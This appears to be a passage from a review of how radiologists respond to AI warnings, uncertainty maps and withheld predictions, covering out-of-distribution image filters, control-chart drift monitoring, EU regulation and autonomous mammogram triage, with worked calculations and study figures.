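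The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. To be sure of the correct answers, the researchers kept only X-rays on which five experts agreed, and these were probably easy to read. On average, the radiologists answered seven of the eight relevant X-rays correctly before seeing the classifier's answer. For each kind of warning, each radiologist saw only one X-ray with the warning and one without when the classifier was right, and one of each when it was wrong.

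Both versions also showed the confidence figure, so a warning beside "51%" mostly repeats what the radiologist can already read. An OOD flag could add new information.

Radensky and colleagues describe a slightly more relevant earlier experiment by Suresh and colleagues. In it, people who had information about the training data were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation when an image was abnormal. Their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one.

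### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of these displays measure trust (how much doctors say they rely on the software), agreement (how often they accept its answer) and accuracy (how often their final answer is correct). A good warning should lower trust and agreement when the software is wrong and leave both unchanged when it is right, so a rise in average trust doesn't show that a warning works.

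Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested uncertainty maps with nine physicians. A network outlined the infected areas on 30 spinal MRI scans. Half of each physician's scans came with a coloured map, made using Monte Carlo dropout, that showed where the outline was uncertain. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

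Duan and colleagues didn't measure whether the physicians found more mistakes with the map. A third of the scans came from the group with the poorest outlines, where a useful map should have lowered trust, but the paper gives no separate trust scores for those scans. The physicians rated the outlines higher when they had the map (3.7 versus 3.4), although the map did not change the outlines. The map marked the faulty area in four of five obvious failures, but it is unknown whether the physicians used that information.

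Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians judged breast images with increasingly detailed advice from software. Their accuracy was about 74% when they saw only the software's label. Adding probabilities made no difference, but adding the tumour's estimated location as well lowered accuracy by about seven points. Trust was slightly higher with the location than with the label alone, but not significantly.

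Clinicians still did better with every version of the software than with none. They also saw the versions in the same order, from least to most detailed, so tiredness may explain some of the fall. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found the reverse pattern among student and qualified radiographers. Saliency maps and confidence figures generally improved accuracy, except when the software was wrong, while reported trust went down.

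A network's stated confidence seems to strongly influence how far doctors trust its answer. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists judged 200 suspicious breast lesions. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with a heat map, and 77.8% with the heat map, the network's answer and its confidence. All four said the confidence affected their trust, and that a figure of 70% to 80% with a plausible heat map could change their minds.

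The researchers had excluded out-of-sample images, so the figure was reasonably informative in this study. On an unfamiliar image, the same habit could lead a radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one that the model gave with high confidence.

Agreement is easier to measure in a working hospital, because it needs no confirmed diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as they read more than 100,000 scans with software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The agreement rate can't show whether they had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but it probably wouldn't reveal a small increase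 in missed clots.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covers 21 studies. None of them assessed whether patients did better, which is a separate question from accuracy.

### Example X-rays beside the answer

Doctors could compare a flagged image with similar ones from the training set. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a related display on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician read 12 chest X-rays. For some of the X-rays, the software showed its diagnosis next to four others on which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The table gives the physicians' accuracy.

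| What the physician saw | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The 70% accuracy with examples applies only to X-rays the software got right, though the paper describes it as the overall accuracy. The software was right on two thirds of the X-rays, so overall accuracy was about 55% with examples, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% without any software. When the software was right, accuracy was five points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

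An X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease always belongs in the right-hand column, because none of the classifier's labels fits it. The examples made no difference to the results in that column. They illustrated the diagnosis the software had chosen, so physicians had to notice for themselves that the patient's X-ray didn't match. The examples were not the X-ray's nearest neighbours in feature space, and Solomon and colleagues did not test whether nearest neighbours would make a mismatch easier to see.

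A persuasive explanation can make it harder to catch the software's mistakes. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an experiment comparing local explanations, which explain the result for one image, with global ones, which explain how the software works in general. When the software was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians tended to trust the software more quickly with local explanations, whether or not its advice was correct.

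### Eleven flags a day

Take again a department with 200 scans a day, two of them unfamiliar, but suppose its detector catches only 60% of unfamiliar scans while still wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. On an average day it produces

- 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 correct flags
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

Over five days, staff would check about 55 flagged scans, or about 11 a day, to find six unfamiliar ones. The detector would miss another four.

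In general, the share of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of scans that are unfamiliar, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of familiar scans it wrongly flags. Here the result is about 11%. Catching every unfamiliar scan would raise it only to 17%.

Reducing false alarms helps more. If f fell to 1% and s stayed at 60%, about 38% of flags would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually also catches fewer unfamiliar scans. If s fell to 30%, the detector would raise two to three flags a day, about a quarter of them correct, and miss most unfamiliar scans.

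The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common unreliable outlines are. Duan and colleagues report that 71% of their alerts correctly identified an unreliable outline, and they consider the other 29%, which were false alarms, acceptable. Their figures imply that about 37% of the test scans had unreliable outlines. If only 1% did, about 4% of the same detector's alerts would be correct at the same threshold.

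Doctors who see many false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm, which is called alert fatigue. In an article in Knowable Magazine, Langlotz estimates that physicians override about half of the warnings from electronic medical records, such as those about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors may also have good reasons to override a warning. But if they dismissed half of all OOD flags without looking closely, a detector that flagged 60% of unfamiliar scans would lead to a proper check of only 30% of those scans.

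In the study by Radensky and colleagues, every X-ray with a mock unusual-image warning really was unusual. The eight doctors never saw a false alarm of that kind, so we can't tell from the study how doctors would respond to frequent ones. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study learned to accept flags that they agreed with 84% of the time. They would probably learn to dismiss a flag that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

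### Whether to hide the classifier's answer

If the software flags an image, it could still show its diagnosis or withhold it. The main reason to withhold it is that a wrong answer can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists made-up AI results for 90 chest X-rays. For four X-rays that showed lung cancer, the result was "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 21% and 33% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. The estimates come from only five radiologists, but the increase is large.

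*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a later study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer. These misses lowered the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, by 32 percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Doctors act differently when software withholds its answer than when they work alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. The software gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all three predictions. The other group saw a message in place of each wrong prediction, stating that the software was deferring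 to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would have withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than usual. Some may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though all of them had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by only two among those who had, though the groups also differed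 in age and training.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and deliberately included a few correct ones. A real OOD detector would make far more mistakes. It would also flag the whole image, so the software would withhold every label. That might reduce the problem, because no displayed label could draw the doctor's attention away from the withheld ones.

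Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied that simpler situation, but with 198 members of the public looking for animals in wildlife photographs that were difficult for the software. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the software had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the software's prediction made people less accurate on average, and they were least accurate when the prediction was wrong and they weren't told that the software had deferred. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task or with every kind of expert.

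Because of false alarms, withholding the software's answer on flagged scans would also deprive physicians of useful help. In the department with 11 flags a day, the software would hide its answers on about ten familiar scans and one unfamiliar scan. Most of the ten answers would probably be correct, and in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, a correct diagnosis from the software raised physicians' accuracy from 45% to 64%.

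Doctors also disagree about whether the software should give an answer when it is less reliable. Radensky and colleagues asked six of the eight doctors in their study, and two didn't want an answer, while four still wanted one in at least some cases. A compromise would be for the radiologist to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. The radiologist would still get a second opinion, and a wrong one couldn't affect their first look at the image, though it could change their mind afterwards.

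Withholding the software's result is less risky where a full human reading is routine. HealthDay (2025) describes a breast-screening method by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in which the software decides alone when it is certain, and radiologists read the rest of the mammograms twice. RSNA reports that the software was certain about 38% of mammograms, and that the method found almost as many cancers as reading every mammogram twice (6.6 per thousand women screened, compared with 6.7). But if the software were certain about an unfamiliar image, no radiologist would look at it.

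## Filtering and monitoring a hospital's images

A filter can reject an unfamiliar image, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier by mistake, before a doctor or the classifier sees it. A monitor can check all of a hospital's images for gradual change. Both matter most when software finishes some cases without a doctor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for both filtering and monitoring a hospital's images. Several of the researchers who built it work in the device research office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the paper is research, not FDA guidance to manufacturers.

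### From features to a control chart

Control charts come from factory quality control. They plot readings in order, with limits that show how much the readings normally vary. The system works as follows:

1. Train a network, and use one of its last layers to turn each image into a list of features.
2. Average the features of all the familiar images to get one reference list.
3. Measure how far each familiar image is from the reference, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances.
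4. Measure a new image in the same way, and flag it if its distance is below μ − 3σ or above μ + 3σ.

If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the limits are 4 and 16. The chart flags an image with a distance of 17, and also one with a distance of 3, which is unusually close to the average. The lower limit is useful because some detectors rate unfamiliar images as more typical than familiar ones, as happened with surgical video, and an upper limit can't catch those images.

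Zamzmi and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists, A and B:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling every number in one list would not change the result. Unfamiliar images should have low similarity to the reference, so for this measure the lower limit is used to flag them.

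### One strange image or a small lasting change

Suppose the chart takes one reading a day and the readings rise from 10 to 12 and stay there. None of them ever crosses the limit of 16, so the chart never raises an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

Here xᵢ is the latest reading, S is the running total, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often σ/2. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h, commonly 4σ. A second running total tracks decreases in the same way.

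With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, k is 1 and h is 8. Each reading of 12 adds 1 to the total, so the alarm sounds on the ninth day. A single reading of 17 adds 6, but each later reading of 10 subtracts 1, so the total returns to zero after six days without an alarm. A three-sigma chart would flag the 17 but none of the 12s. Lowering k or h makes the CUSUM alarm sound earlier but also causes more false alarms.

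### How well the charts worked

For the chest tests, Zamzmi and colleagues used a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network only to separate healthy X-rays from abnormal ones, using no unfamiliar images. For the CT test, they trained a network on both the familiar slices, which cut across the body, and the unfamiliar ones, which run along it. That network had therefore already learned the difference it was supposed to detect.

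In the table, sensitivity is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of familiar images that it accepts. Deep SVDD is a competing detector that learns to enclose the features of familiar images in a small sphere.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Control chart: sensitivity / specificity | Deep SVDD: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices along the body | 98.5% / 88.4% | 87.2% / 92.4% |
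| Adult chest X-rays | Other scans and X-rays | 98.4% / 99.1% | 90.7% / 96.2% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% / 85.1% | 68.5% / 83.4% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% / 82.6% | Not given |

If the distances followed a bell curve, three-sigma limits would flag about one familiar image in 370. In the test with children's X-rays, the limits flagged about one in seven. Zamzmi and colleagues consider the bell curve a reasonable assumption for most large samples, but a hospital should check the false-alarm rate on its own images before relying on that assumption.

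The specificity in the chest tests is also puzzling. It doesn't depend on the unfamiliar images, so with the same adult X-rays, features and limits, it should have been the same whether those images were bone X-rays or children's chests. It was 99.1% in one case and 85.1% in the other, so something else about the tests must have differed.

The researchers then simulated 60 days at a hospital that takes 100 images a day, and charted each day's average. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were unfamiliar. In the second, the share rose to 3–5% for CT slices and children's X-rays, and to 2–4% for images other than chest X-rays. CUSUM detected the increase in CT slices two days after it began, and the increase in images other than chest X-rays on the day it began. The three-sigma chart of daily averages first flagged the CT increase on day 34, but after that most daily averages stayed within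 its limits.

The comparison may have put the three-sigma chart at a disadvantage. Zamzmi and colleagues describe setting its limits from the spread of in-distribution images, but an average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image. In the example above, the usual limits for such an average would be 9.4 and 10.6, not 4 and 16. If the researchers used the wider limits, narrower ones might have detected the change sooner.

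For children's X-rays, CUSUM also raised false alarms before the change. The researchers suggest that some older children's X-rays look like adults', but that would explain missed children's X-rays better than false alarms.

The simulation was also an odd test of gradual drift, because it added a few very different images a day. When those images were not chest X-rays, the chart for single images would have flagged nearly all of them anyway. CUSUM should be most useful when every image changes slightly, as with an ageing scanner, but the simulation did not include that.

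Zamzmi and colleagues also write that their charts adjust the limits as new data arrive, but their method fixes the limits using the training images. Fixed limits are probably safer here, because limits updated from incoming images could gradually shift along with the drift and fail to detect it.

An alarm shows that something has changed without identifying the cause. CUSUM detected children's X-rays in a test, but the researchers warn against assuming from a similar alarm that patients' ages have changed, since a new site or new settings could produce the same chart. Staff could narrow the search by keeping separate charts for different groups. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a simulation of monitoring for two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts, selected images by sex, age, inpatient status, view, season and the presence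 of artefacts. If only the chart for inpatients drifted, staff could start by checking the portable machines used on the wards.

### Turning away the wrong kind of image

A hospital that knows what mistakes to expect can filter out some images more directly. *A knee cannot have lung disease* proposes in-distribution voting for a chest X-ray classifier. The classifier scores 15 labels (14 findings and "no finding") separately from 0 to 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low.

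The researchers added images of other things to the training set, with a target of zero for every label. The filter then accepts an image only if at least one label's score exceeds that label's threshold. If every threshold were 0.3, the filter would accept an image of a healthy chest that scored 0.8 for "no finding" and reject an image of a knee whose highest score was 0.04.

The table gives the AUROC for telling chest X-rays from three collections of other X-rays. Both voting versions used 3,088 extra training images.

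| Detector | Various body parts | Arms, shoulders and hands | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 67.5% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Energy | 67.2% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Voting, trained with everyday photographs | 93.8% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Voting, trained with photographs and X-rays | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

The last row has an advantage because its extra X-rays came from the same collection as the various body parts in the first column. When the researchers trained the voting filter with only children's hands as example X-rays, it separated hands from chests perfectly but reached just 71% on the various body parts. The Mahalanobis distance came close to the best results without any such examples, so it may be easier to use with a finished classifier.

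Adding the 3,088 photographs and X-rays didn't harm diagnosis. The average AUROC across the labels was 83.3%, compared with 83.0% before. Adding 217,818 photographs lowered it to 80.2%.

A classifier's rejection of every label is easy to understand, but it doesn't identify the image as a knee X-ray. It is also unreliable for detecting unfamiliar diseases, because a chest X-ray with an unlisted disease might score highly for "no finding" and pass the filter.

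Images of the right body part can still be unsuitable. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, 2025) developed and tested a set of checks on data from 39 centres in seven countries. They designed the pipeline for cleaning research collections, not for screening images as they arrive, but hospitals face many of the same problems.

The image-quality check accepted 96.7% of good X-rays but flagged only 34.0% of poor ones. It missed most of those with scratches or missing pixels, but flagged all the other poor X-rays, including blurred and low-contrast ones. A hospital would want to know which faults a filter detects, because a sensitivity of either 34% or 100% would mislead on its own.

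The pipeline also removes printed text, which a classifier might otherwise use as a shortcut. In 0.47% of cases, it mistakenly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. A filter that edits images can therefore create artefacts, so it should keep the original for the doctor to see.

Selby and colleagues also found problems with the metadata in X-ray files, which is otherwise an easy way to spot a new scanner. The series description field gave the view in only 56.5% of files, and relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as frontal in 2.9% of those. A metadata rule is still worth having, but checking the image as well would catch some of its mistakes.

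### When a simple check is enough

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether the second check needs a neural network. Its retinal filter accepts only standard colour photographs and rejects everything else, including other kinds of retinal image. The researchers all work for VUNO, a company that sells retinal AI. They calculated 39 measurements a person can name, such as brightness, colour and roundness, and gave them to a classifier made of 100 decision trees. They then compared this classifier with the neural network ResNet18.

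The trees and the network both reached an AUROC of 100% on the internal and external tests. At the lowest resolution, the trees classified 99.9% of the 15,234 external images correctly and the network 99.7%. At full resolution, the trees classified 98.8% correctly and the network 100%.

Only 597 of the external images were standard retinal photographs, so a filter that rejected every image would have been right 96.1% of the time. The paper also states that the external test collections were not used in training, but it lists the same collections of skin photographs and bowel images in both the training data and the external test, so the test may be less independent than described.

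The trees' speed advantage also depends on whether a hospital reloads the software for each patient. The trees took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the network on an ordinary processor. But loading the network took 173 of those 183 milliseconds, and a hospital could keep it loaded between patients. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the trees took 16.

The stronger argument for using the trees is that people can check how a prediction was reached. The researchers used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the measurements behind it. The most influential measurements were how close the visible area was to a circle, whether all the corners were dark, and how uniform the texture was. A technician can look at an image and confirm that the visible area isn't round and the corners aren't dark. The network's heat maps were almost the same for a standard photograph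 and an angiogram of the retina, though only the photograph was a familiar type of image.

Simple measurements don't always work this well. Zamzmi and colleagues found that basic brightness and texture statistics could not separate chest X-rays from other medical images on a control chart. Unlike that chart, the retinal filter used measurements designed around the known shape of a retinal photograph and had thousands of examples of what to reject. Brightness histograms did well at detecting new MRI scanners but missed most new CT scanners.

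A simple check is enough when developers can specify the difference in advance and measure it directly, as with the wrong body part, the wrong view or an unlisted scanner. A new disease in an ordinary retinal photograph would not change the image's circular outline or dark corners, so a check based on those features would miss it. Only a detector that responds to anatomy might find it.

### What rules and registries cover

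Regulators and hospitals deciding whether to trust the software also care why a filter flags an image. The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that fall under the Medical Device Regulation as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, notice anomalies and stop it. The article gives makers a reason to detect unfamiliar images and drift, but it doesn't prescribe a method or an error rate.

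The duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed it to 2 August 2028. Makers still need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, and higher-risk devices must be assessed by an independent organisation to get one.

Approval before sale can't show how a product will behave after a hospital changes its scanners. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, for monitoring products in use. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality registry*, the registry collects the AI's results, patient and scan details, and information from radiologists' reports, and lets a practice compare its figures with national benchmarks. A fall in agreement between the software and the reports could reveal drift. But measuring agreement requires a radiologist's report,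 which doesn't exist when the software reads an image alone.

### When no radiologist reads the image

Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced in September that its breast-screening software had received a CE certificate for what the company calls autonomous triage. When the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it can report the mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers organised screening, and each country's guidelines determine whether programmes can use the software this way.

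The change from Vara's previous certificate matters because autonomous triage may leave nobody to notice an implant or a badly positioned breast. Vara (2025) describes the previous certificate, from October 2025, which is for software that acts as an independent second reader, so a radiologist could still notice either one.

AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* describes ChestLink, which reports normal-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its maker reported a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 X-rays. At that sensitivity, ChestLink would miss about one in 100 abnormal X-rays, so the claim of no clinically relevant errors depends on which misses the company counted as relevant.

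In PRAIM, the main study behind Vara's certificate, radiologists read the mammograms with AI support and chose for themselves when to use it, as The Next Web points out. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. The results are encouraging for AI-supported reading, but they don't show how many cancers the software would miss when working alone, or what it would do with an unfamiliar mammogram.

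According to a company post, Vara's safeguard is a monitoring system called ATMON that tracks mammography hardware, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall (calling women back for more tests). If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. This resembles a control chart but adds an automatic response, which Zamzmi and colleagues did not test.

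Some of these signals, such as the cancer detection rate, can take months to show a problem. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000, or about 13 a month. Chance alone makes that monthly count vary by nearly four. If the software began to miss a fifth of the cancers, the count would fall by fewer than three. The site would have to screen about 15,000 women, over seven or eight months, before the total shortfall reached twice the chance variation. A chart of image features doesn't depend on diagnoses, so it could show within days that the images had changed, though not whether the software was missing cancers.

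Monitoring a site also can't protect an individual woman whose mammogram is unusual. Neither the press release nor the post describes a check for unfamiliar individual images. According to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, an earlier version of the product sorted mammograms into "normal", "no classification" and highly suspicious based on the AI's confidence. If autonomous triage also relies on confidence, it could share the weaknesses of softmax confidence.

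An opaque score matters more when no radiologist reads the image. A radiologist who sees ink, a pacemaker or a child's chest can ignore the software without knowing how its detector works. In autonomous reading, the score determines whether a radiologist sees the image. If the score is wrong and no one can tell what produced it, the mistake may stay hidden until the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

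False alarms matter less when software reads images autonomously. A flagged mammogram goes to a radiologist, as it would have without the software, and no warning interrupts a doctor who is already reading it. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of the mammograms that the software would have reported, radiologists would read that 5% and the programme would keep most of its saving. A screening programme can therefore use a much stricter threshold than a busy department where doctors see alerts on their screens.

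The hospital could also ask radiologists to read a random sample of the mammograms the software reported alone. If 1% of those contained something visibly unfamiliar, such as an implant the training set lacked, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample would be much weaker evidence about missed cancers. Even if radiologists found none in 300 mammograms, there could still be missed cancers in about 1% of the mammograms the software reported alone, which is higher than the rate of cancer in the whole screened population. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 mammograms with no missed cancers, and would cover only cancers that radiologists can see.
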